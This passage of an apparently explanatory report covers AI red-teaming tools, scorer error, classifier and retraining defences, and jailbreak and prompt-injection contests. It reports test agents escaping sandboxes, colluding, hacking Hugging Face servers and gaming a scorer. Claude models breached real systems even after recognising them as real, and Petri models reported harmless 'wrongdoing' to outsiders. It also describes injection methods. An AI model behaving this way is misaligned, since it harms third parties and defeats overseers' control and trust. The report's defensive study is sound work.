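| garak | NVIDIA | Known kinds of failure, mostly with ready-made inputs | Developers and researchers who want a standard check | Failures that appear only in a longer conversation, and new kinds of attack |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Whatever the red team sets up, including images and long conversations | Microsoft's red team and others who can write code | Harms that only a specialist or a sensitive reader would recognise |
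| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Models and finished products, including data leaks and prompt injection | Companies that build products on models | Risks that the user didn't describe or select |
| Petri | Meridian Labs | Deception, flattery and other misbehaviour in simulated situations | Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and researchers | Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |

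In garak, each probe is designed to cause one kind of failure and a detector checks whether it occurred. This design is convenient for running the same tests on many models, but the ready-made inputs become outdated unless somebody maintains them. PyRIT is more flexible because testers can combine their own inputs, attack strategies and scorers. Microsoft's team finds its AI scorers good enough for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but asks specialists about medicine or cybersecurity.

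Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Foundation Models* explains how a company can scan a foundation model for weaknesses. The company describes the model and its intended users, and chooses which attacks to run. The scan's report lists the weaknesses found, suggests fixes, and gives a reason for each pass or failure. The guide calls the scan only a first step towards a secure product.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo. According to the project's code page, Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, though its code is still open for anyone to inspect. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was closing its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. It told customers moving their tests to check any AI scorer before relying on it.

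Promptfoo's popularity is hard to measure. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, claim that its users include more than 350,000 developers, as well as teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 (more than 125 companies). The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives only 125,000 developers and "30-plus" Fortune 500 companies. The figures may count different things, and neither set shows that the tool finds the flaws that matter.

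The purchase also created a conflict of interest, because OpenAI now owns a tool that customers can use to compare its models with those of its rivals. Promptfoo's guide includes an example that compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a model from DeepSeek. Anthropic instead handed its testing tool, Petri, to a nonprofit, which took over development in May 2026, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic hopes other companies will then see Petri's results as neutral.

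### What Petri tests

Petri tests an AI model for bad behaviour in situations that a researcher describes in ordinary language. Another model, the auditor, acts out the situation by playing the user and inventing results for any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores each conversation for deception, flattery and other faults, and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read.

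When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it reported testing 14 models in 111 situations. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. The company also said that 111 situations were too few to explore many unusual cases.

In the trial, several models that had broad powers in a fictional company tried to report its wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A test with a fixed list of forbidden requests would probably have missed this behaviour, since nobody had asked the models to do anything wrong.

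Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The third version has an optional add-on that makes tests more realistic by using the target model's real system prompt and usual surrounding software. This should help with models that recognise a test, but even a perfectly realistic simulation covers only the situations that researchers think of. Describing a later experiment, Anthropic called evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment", meaning bad behaviour outside tests.

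### How scoring mistakes distort the results

The accuracy of an attack success rate depends on the scorer, which labels each attempt a success or a failure. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts and 100 truly succeed. The scorer catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 failures. It therefore reports 288 successes, of which 90 (31%) are real and 198 are false. The reported attack success rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

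The table shows what the same scorer would report for other numbers of true successes.

| True successes in 10,000 attempts | Reported successes | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,080 | 83% |
| 100 | 288 | 31% |
| 50 | 244 | 18% |
| 0 | 200 | 0% |

The scorer works well only when attacks often succeed. Even for a perfect model, it would report 200 successful attacks. If a repair cut the true number of successes from 100 to 50, the reported number would fall by only 15%, and the developer might abandon the repair.

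A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can correct the reported success rate. If *r* is the reported rate, *c* is the share of successes the scorer catches and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly flags as successes, the true rate is (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). In the example, the true rate is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. If *f* were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same 288 reports would imply about 43 true successes instead of 100.

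People can read all 288 flagged responses and remove the false alarms. Finding the ten successes that the scorer missed is harder, because they are among the 9,712 responses it passed. A random sample of 300 of those would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one.

### What counts as a success

Scorers also disagree because they use different definitions of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Sixty-six reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the scorer decide what counted as harm.

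Wan and colleagues ran eight scorers on the same responses from two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. For one of the two attacks they tried, a researcher also read all 1,040 responses and found 48 successes. The table compares four of the scorers with her labels.

| Scorer | Reported successes | Of these, also successes to the human reader | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 |
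| Llama Guard 3 (a safety classifier from Meta) | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 |

OpenAI Moderation counted 58 responses as successes and humans counted 48, but only 13 responses were in both groups. The totals were close because the 45 responses it wrongly counted largely offset the 35 it missed. A developer who checked only the total would think the scorer worked well, even though most of the conversations it flagged would be the wrong ones to repair.

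The choice of scorer could reverse a comparison between the models. According to the human labels, attacks succeeded at similar rates, 4.2% on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3, partly because it missed many of Llama-3's responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

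Some of the disagreements were about what counts as harm. When the testers asked Llama-3 for fake news, it once responded with an absurd story about pirates. Two scorers flagged it as violent, while two others treated it as a parody. Checking a response against a list of refusal phrases only shows whether the model refused, so a useless joke can be counted as a successful attack.

The attack success rate also depends on which scores count as a success. One AI judge rated a model's responses from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3% for the same responses.

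The human labels can't settle every dispute, because the lead researcher assigned them alone and couldn't check all the claims in the responses. The models are also old and small, and the experiment used a single set of English requests. Large differences seem much more reliable. All eight scorers rated the second attack stronger by at least 58 percentage points. If two models differ by only two or three points, a developer should check a sample by hand and try another scorer before calling one safer.

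### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models under test directly harmed another company by breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the break-in happened.

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task took place in a closed environment and required the model to retrieve a hidden piece of text. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of the AI agents working on those tasks escaped onto the internet through flaws in software that the test environments shared. They also used that software to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately.

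The agents then looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct text by cheating. But they had read that the scorer would check how they found it, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

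OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards of its public products or the programs that monitor a model's written reasoning. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it had by then studied the incident and improved its monitoring for similar behaviour, which makes this attack easier to detect than an unfamiliar one.

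People also missed chances to stop the tests. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand what those signs meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

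Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what OpenAI knew in May therefore comes mainly from the company's own investigation.

OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and it is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

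### The breaches Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found six in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems without permission. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the access.

The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The machines were in fact online, and when Claude reached real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

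The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It wrote in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that it had broken into a real system. This could mean newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled incidents aren't enough to show it.

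Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but later acknowledged that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to discover the earliest incident. It added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have found it.

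Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. Nolan (2026) reports that it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes tighter containment and monitoring, new rules for outside companies that run tests, and the transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

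Both developers had removed safeguards on purpose. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, but leaving them on would have hidden what the model could do if an attacker got past them. Such tests are safe only if the environment stays closed, which is harder to ensure with a more capable model. A developer can reduce the danger by checking every connection before the test, watching the model throughout and telling it clearly what it may attack.

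Anthropic has also added a version of the accident to its pre-release tests. The model gets a cybersecurity task in a deliberately misconfigured environment, where it can succeed only by breaking the rules. The test shows whether the model will stop, although a model that recognises the test may stop there and still carry on in a real accident.

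## Trials of fixes: retraining, filters and layers of safeguards

After testers find a failure, the developer can retrain the model, put a filter around it or limit what the product may do. Researchers test a fix by counting how many attacks succeed before and after it, including attacks the developer didn't use to create the fix. They also count how many harmless requests the system refuses.

### Retraining on discovered failures

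In the simplest kind of retraining, the developer collects inputs that made the model misbehave, pairs each with a good response and trains the model on the pairs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated a repeated version of this in *ReSI* and tried it on four models.

Each round has three stages. First, three automated red-teaming tools attack the current model, and the system keeps only the attacks that worked. It then runs small training trials that combine each source of attacks with different training methods. One method teaches the model to criticise its own answers. Another pairs each harmful request with a harmless one in similar wording, so that the model learns to judge the content instead of the phrasing. Finally, the two most promising combinations get a full training run, and an AI agent adjusts them if the results are poor.

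A retrained model replaces the current one only if it is safer on a validation set and stays within three percentage points of the original model both at answering harmless requests and at following instructions. If each model were compared with the previous one instead, performance could drop three points in every round and be much worse after ten. The loop stops when no candidate passes. This happened after one to three successful rounds, depending on the model.

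The table shows results before and after the whole process. The first three columns of results are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | WildJailbreak (same collection as the training requests) | HarmBench (not used in training) | X-Teaming (adapts during a conversation) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.05% → 0.45% | 3.75% → 0% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
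| Ministral | 85.15% → 2.60% | 53.50% → 3.00% | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek | 35.15% → 0.70% | 33.25% → 2.00% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin | 2.10% → 0.35% | 0.25% → 0.25% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are the most informative, because the training used no attacks from that tool. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, so the models had learned more than how to recognise the attacks used in training. Attacks succeeded 56.69% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best commercial model in the comparison.

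The success rate of a fourth attack, H-CoT, fell from 72–100% to 0–18%. This is weaker evidence because Zheng and colleagues also used H-CoT requests to choose between candidate models. They also used some of the harmless requests for both choosing a model and testing it. Each comparison rests on a single run, and the automatic judge counted only complete compliance as a success, so a response with some forbidden content could still be counted as safe.

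A fix that works on one model may do little for another. Zheng and colleagues also tested MAGIC, a method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other. MAGIC reduced X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen to 16.98%, the same as the full loop, but on DeepSeek the rate fell only from 98.74% to 97.48%. The other rival method came from *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which used an AI agent to repair failures such as flattery and political bias. Against that method, X-Teaming still succeeded about 69% of the time on average.

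OpenAI has used the same idea on a much larger scale against prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which they call OpenAI's most robust model to prompt injection so far. The attacker reliably broke earlier models up to GPT-5.5 and found more successful attacks than human testers did. The project used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, so few other companies could copy it.

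### Whether old failures return

All repairs change the same weights, so a new repair can undo an earlier one. Developers can guard against this by mixing earlier safety examples into the new training data. In DeepSeek's third round, these made up a fifth of the examples.

None of the four models got worse on HarmBench, which suggests that their existing defences survived. However, the comparison covers only the first and last versions of each model, so it can't show whether an attack that stopped working after round one worked again after round three. A developer would have to rerun the old attacks to find out.

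In Qwen's second round, more safety training did not always help, though the counts behind this finding are small. After a small trial, the H-CoT attack succeeded on 8 of 50 requests. After a full run with four times as many examples, it succeeded on 13, and the model's score for following instructions fell six points below the original's. The system rejected that version but used it as the starting point for another kind of training. After 20 steps of this, H-CoT succeeded only twice and the instruction score was back within the limit. After 50 steps, H-CoT succeeded four times, so the system kept the 20-step version.

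Retraining can also make a model less capable. Ministral's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 71% to 66%, while the other three models did at least as well as before.

Nobody knows how long such repairs last in a model that keeps changing. Anthropic had AI agents develop training fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, which commercial models often go through.

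### Filters built from written rules

A filter does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's best-known filters are safety classifiers, separate models that check what users send and what the main model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company builds them.

The developer starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals. The permitted list is there because a classifier trained only on forbidden material would refuse too much. A model without safety training then writes requests and responses of every kind on both lists. Other programs translate and reword these examples and disguise some of them as known jailbreaks. The developer adds ordinary harmless text and trains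 two classifiers on the whole collection. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples, without waiting to collect real ones.

Sharma and colleagues first built a very strict prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. One apparent success depended on a software bug that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged the response. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

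The team then built a more practical version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary of the research, reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that this rise wasn't statistically significant, which means only that the sample was too small to rule out chance.

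The filter did worse in a public challenge. Nobody got past it on all eight of Anthropic's questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the 339 participants who got past it on at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours in total.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Attackers could break a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in code words, so that neither the input nor the output looked dangerous alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that checks the response together with the request.

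This cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheap first check and sent only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier. Frequent false alarms from the first check are acceptable because they lead to a review by the classifier instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that takes numbers the main model has already computed, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each piece of text, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. There, a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores decided the outcome.

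The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
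| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and convincing. According to Anthropic, the last design adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. The evidence on safety is thinner, because the testers found few serious jailbreaks. If the last design were exactly as vulnerable as the third, a test of 198,000 queries would turn up at most one serious jailbreak about half the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, this would happen about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence for reading both sides of the exchange than for any one design.

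No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last design in about 1,700 hours. The third design's bounty programme also produced no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, expert testers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% of 2025 to the new 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version of the old design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

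### The price of false refusals

If a model receives a billion harmless requests a day, a filter that wrongly refuses 0.1% of them blocks a million. A rate of 0.05% would block half a million, and the prototype's rate of 44% would block 440 million.

Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose that 10,000 of the billion requests are harmful and the filter catches 95% of those. It then stops 9,500 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. That ratio might be acceptable if the filter prevents help with chemical weapons, but it would be terrible for a bank that only wants to stop its chatbot from recommending shares.

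A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests, so a low attack success rate means little unless the developer also reports those refusals. Cunningham and colleagues made some of their comparisons fairer by setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat.

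Sharma and colleagues also found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable than average for questions about chemistry. A filter that hardly affects most people could still make a chatbot frustrating for a pharmacist or a chemistry student.

### How much a second layer adds

Developers often combine safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 10%.

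In most real cases, the misses of two layers of safeguards are partly correlated. If each layer misses a share *m* of attacks and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between misses | Share that gets past both layers | Successes in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

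Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of successful attacks. A bank that builds its filter from the same foundation model as its chatbot may therefore get much less protection than the simple multiplication suggests.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of their prototype added, using a sample of the prompts that its attackers had written. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% of the time against one with it. Safety training did little, perhaps because many attackers had reworded the questions until they seemed harmless. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%. Adding an output classifier then stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, which reduced the rate to 0.5%.

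The layers in the 2026 system seem to complement each other better than two ordinary classifiers would. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers, probably because the probe uses the main model's internal calculations while the separate classifiers use only the text. Combining the probe with a classifier also let the fewest attacks through. But these tests used attacks that people had already written. An attacker who knows about both layers will look for inputs that get past both, so the layers may miss more of the same attacks in the future.

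False refusals also add up across layers. If either of two layers can block a request and each wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block up to 0.2%. A developer can avoid this by blocking only the requests that both layers flag, but then an attack needs to get past only one of them. If each layer independently misses 10% of attacks, 19% would get through. The first stage of a two-stage filter therefore has to be very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though it also flagged about 10% of ordinary traffic in the design without a probe.

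### Limits on what a product may do

The bank can also assume that an attack will sometimes work and limit the damage. The simplest way is to restrict the chatbot's permissions, by removing its access to payments or capping what it can pay in each conversation. If the cap is $100 and planted text takes control of the chatbot in 1,000 conversations, customers can lose at most $100,000 in payments. Neither limit stops the chatbot from giving customers false information.

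Isolation gives a system access only to what it needs. The bank could run the chatbot on a machine that can reach only the rate sheet and the current customer's account, so that a hijacked conversation can't expose another customer's. This protection depends on ordinary software, which failed in OpenAI's 2026 test incident, and on people setting it up correctly, which didn't happen in Anthropic's.

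Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before it happens. It works best for rare and important actions, since a customer who has to approve every small step may soon stop reading the requests. If the chatbot writes the payment summary the customer sees, planted text could distort the summary as well as the payment, so the bank's own software should display the recipient and amount directly from the payment order.

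The bank can test these limits without finding a new jailbreak. Its testers take the place of the model, send every command that a hijacked chatbot could send, and check which ones the bank's systems accept. The systems apply permissions the same way each time, so this test is much more conclusive than a sample of conversations. But the limits also make the chatbot less useful, because it can't pay a customer's bills if it isn't allowed to make payments.

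### How a fix reaches users

A fix protects people only when it reaches the copy of the model they use. Some companies pin their product to a particular version of a hosted model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. A bank that spent weeks testing its chatbot with one version might have good reason not to switch to a new one immediately.

| How the product uses the model | When a new filter arrives | When a retrained model arrives |
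|---|---|---|
| Hosted, always the latest version | At once | At once |
| Hosted, pinned to an old version | At once, if the developer also applies it to old versions | When the company updates its product |
| Downloaded weights | Only if the owner installs one | Never in the existing copy, which the owner has to replace |

Filters can therefore spread faster than retraining. The developer runs the computers that serve a pinned model, so it can put a new filter in front of the old weights. It can do the same for a current model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. A retrained model reaches a pinned product only when the customer switches to it. If pinned products account for 30% of a model's use and half of the use still pinned switches every three months, 7.5% of the use still depends on the old version after six months. The developer can speed up the switch by retiring the old version,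 but customers then have to test again in a hurry.

A careful owner of downloaded weights can install a filter or replace the model with a repaired version, but someone who wants the harmful behaviour will do neither, and can remove any filter that came with the weights. Fine-tuned copies are harder to replace, because their owners would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model. Developers who publish weights therefore have more reason to find serious flaws before release.

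### Raising the attacker's cost

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Defenders reply, much as Microsoft's red team does, that a safeguard can reduce harm by making attacks harder, even if someone gets past it. Anthropic argues that the few jailbreaks that beat its classifiers take far more effort to find. In the tests of the 2026 designs, participants found four universal jailbreaks for the old pair of classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. They found one for the classifier that reads the whole exchange, which took 100 hours. That is only one case, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others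 can use it without repeating the work.

A successful jailbreak may also produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude on difficult science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had fooled the old classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference worries them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

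Partial protection matters most for tasks with many steps. Based on their most successful tester's results, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a task is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this calculation as an illustration rather than an estimate. It treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and a real attacker could try again or find the missing step elsewhere.

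Quick detection limits the harm from attacks that get through. If people use a new jailbreak 100 times a day, blocking it after two days instead of 30 cuts its total uses from 3,000 to 200. Anthropic points out that it left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge, whereas in a real product it could update them and investigate users who repeatedly trigger them. The challenge also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

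Quick detection helps little when a single successful attack could cause a disaster. It doesn't help at all with a downloaded model, because the developer can't see how people use it.

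## Outside testers: competitions, bug bounties and government institutes

A developer's own red team is small, and its members may share the assumptions of the people who built the model. Outside testers add people and different ideas. They include hobbyists competing for prizes, government institutes and other companies. Amazon researchers, for example, found a bypass in Claude Fable 5.

### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

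From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules in a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The main sponsor was the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed to the $171,800 in prizes.

Zou and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. In each of its 44 scenarios, an agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants had a goal that required the agent to break those rules. For example, one agent could look up the medical records of 100 patients but had to show each patient only their own, and the contestant's goal was to see somebody else's. The agents ran on 22 models, and the organisers hid the models' names.

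Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded in more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%). Every model failed in every scenario at least once. The table shows five of the models, using figures from Gray Swan (2025). The last column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
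|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 91% |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 99.9% |

Attacks succeeded more than four times as often against Llama as against Claude, but a patient attacker would probably get past either. The calculation is rough, because some scenarios were harder than others and contestants learned from their failures. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attacks on GPT-4.5 succeeded slightly more often.

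Prompt injection worked much better than attacking the agent directly in conversation. Zou and colleagues give success rates of 27.1% for prompt injection, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% for both together. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports the 12.7% as the average success rate, but only 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, so the three percentages probably leave out many failed attempts. They are good evidence that prompt injection worked better, but not of how often a single attempt succeeds.

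Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models were the most likely to work on others, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One reusable framing worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in 33% on models from Meta and Cohere.

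### A second contest, for hidden prompt injections

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that allowed only prompt injection. The planted text usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking for urgent emails mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

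The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of 37 scenarios, whereas no model in the first contest did so in any scenario. Part of that improvement may be because contestants made only about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, compared with 110,000 on the best model in 2025.

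Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. The developer of a weak model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on a strong one, but the strong model's developer would learn little from attacks on the weak one.

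The number of successful attacks against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. In FreeBSD, by contrast, the rate of newly disclosed flaws fell over six years. But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so some of the successful attacks were probably small variations on the same attack. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

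### What contests reveal about real attackers

The contestants knew much more than most real attackers would. In the second contest, they could read the whole conversation preceding their planted text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A fraudster who plants text in an invoice doesn't know what the bank's customer has asked or which tools the chatbot has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

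That limit applies only to the kind of attack they tested. Contestants could plant text in only one place and had a single turn to succeed. A criminal can spend months on one target, adapt to the agent's replies and combine planted text with a flaw in ordinary software.

Prizes also affect what people look for. Gray Swan paid for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to beat a model in a scenario. The top five contestants in 2025 each had 924 unique successes, the total for beating 21 models in all 44 scenarios, so they may have run out of targets. A criminal, by contrast, needs only one profitable attack and has a strong reason to keep it secret.

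Some contestants got credit by exploiting the scoring rather than a weakness in the model. One agent's rules prohibited French, and a contestant got credit for making it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Zou and colleagues found such cases when they read a sample of the 62,000 successes, but they don't estimate how many there were in total.

Contests give better evidence about which models are harder to attack. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that people who keep inventing attacks test a model more realistically than a fixed list of attacks does. It adds that the results can help customers compare models. This would partly solve the used-car problem, in which buyers can't tell which products are safer. But Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models in the 2025 results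 anonymous at their developers' request.

Gray Swan now repeats the prompt-injection contest with new scenarios. It held five rounds between April and August 2026 or earlier that year, and has since organised a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the software that customers use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Testing agents in this software should make the results more realistic, since the software can block some attacks and make others possible.

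### How OpenAI's bug bounties work

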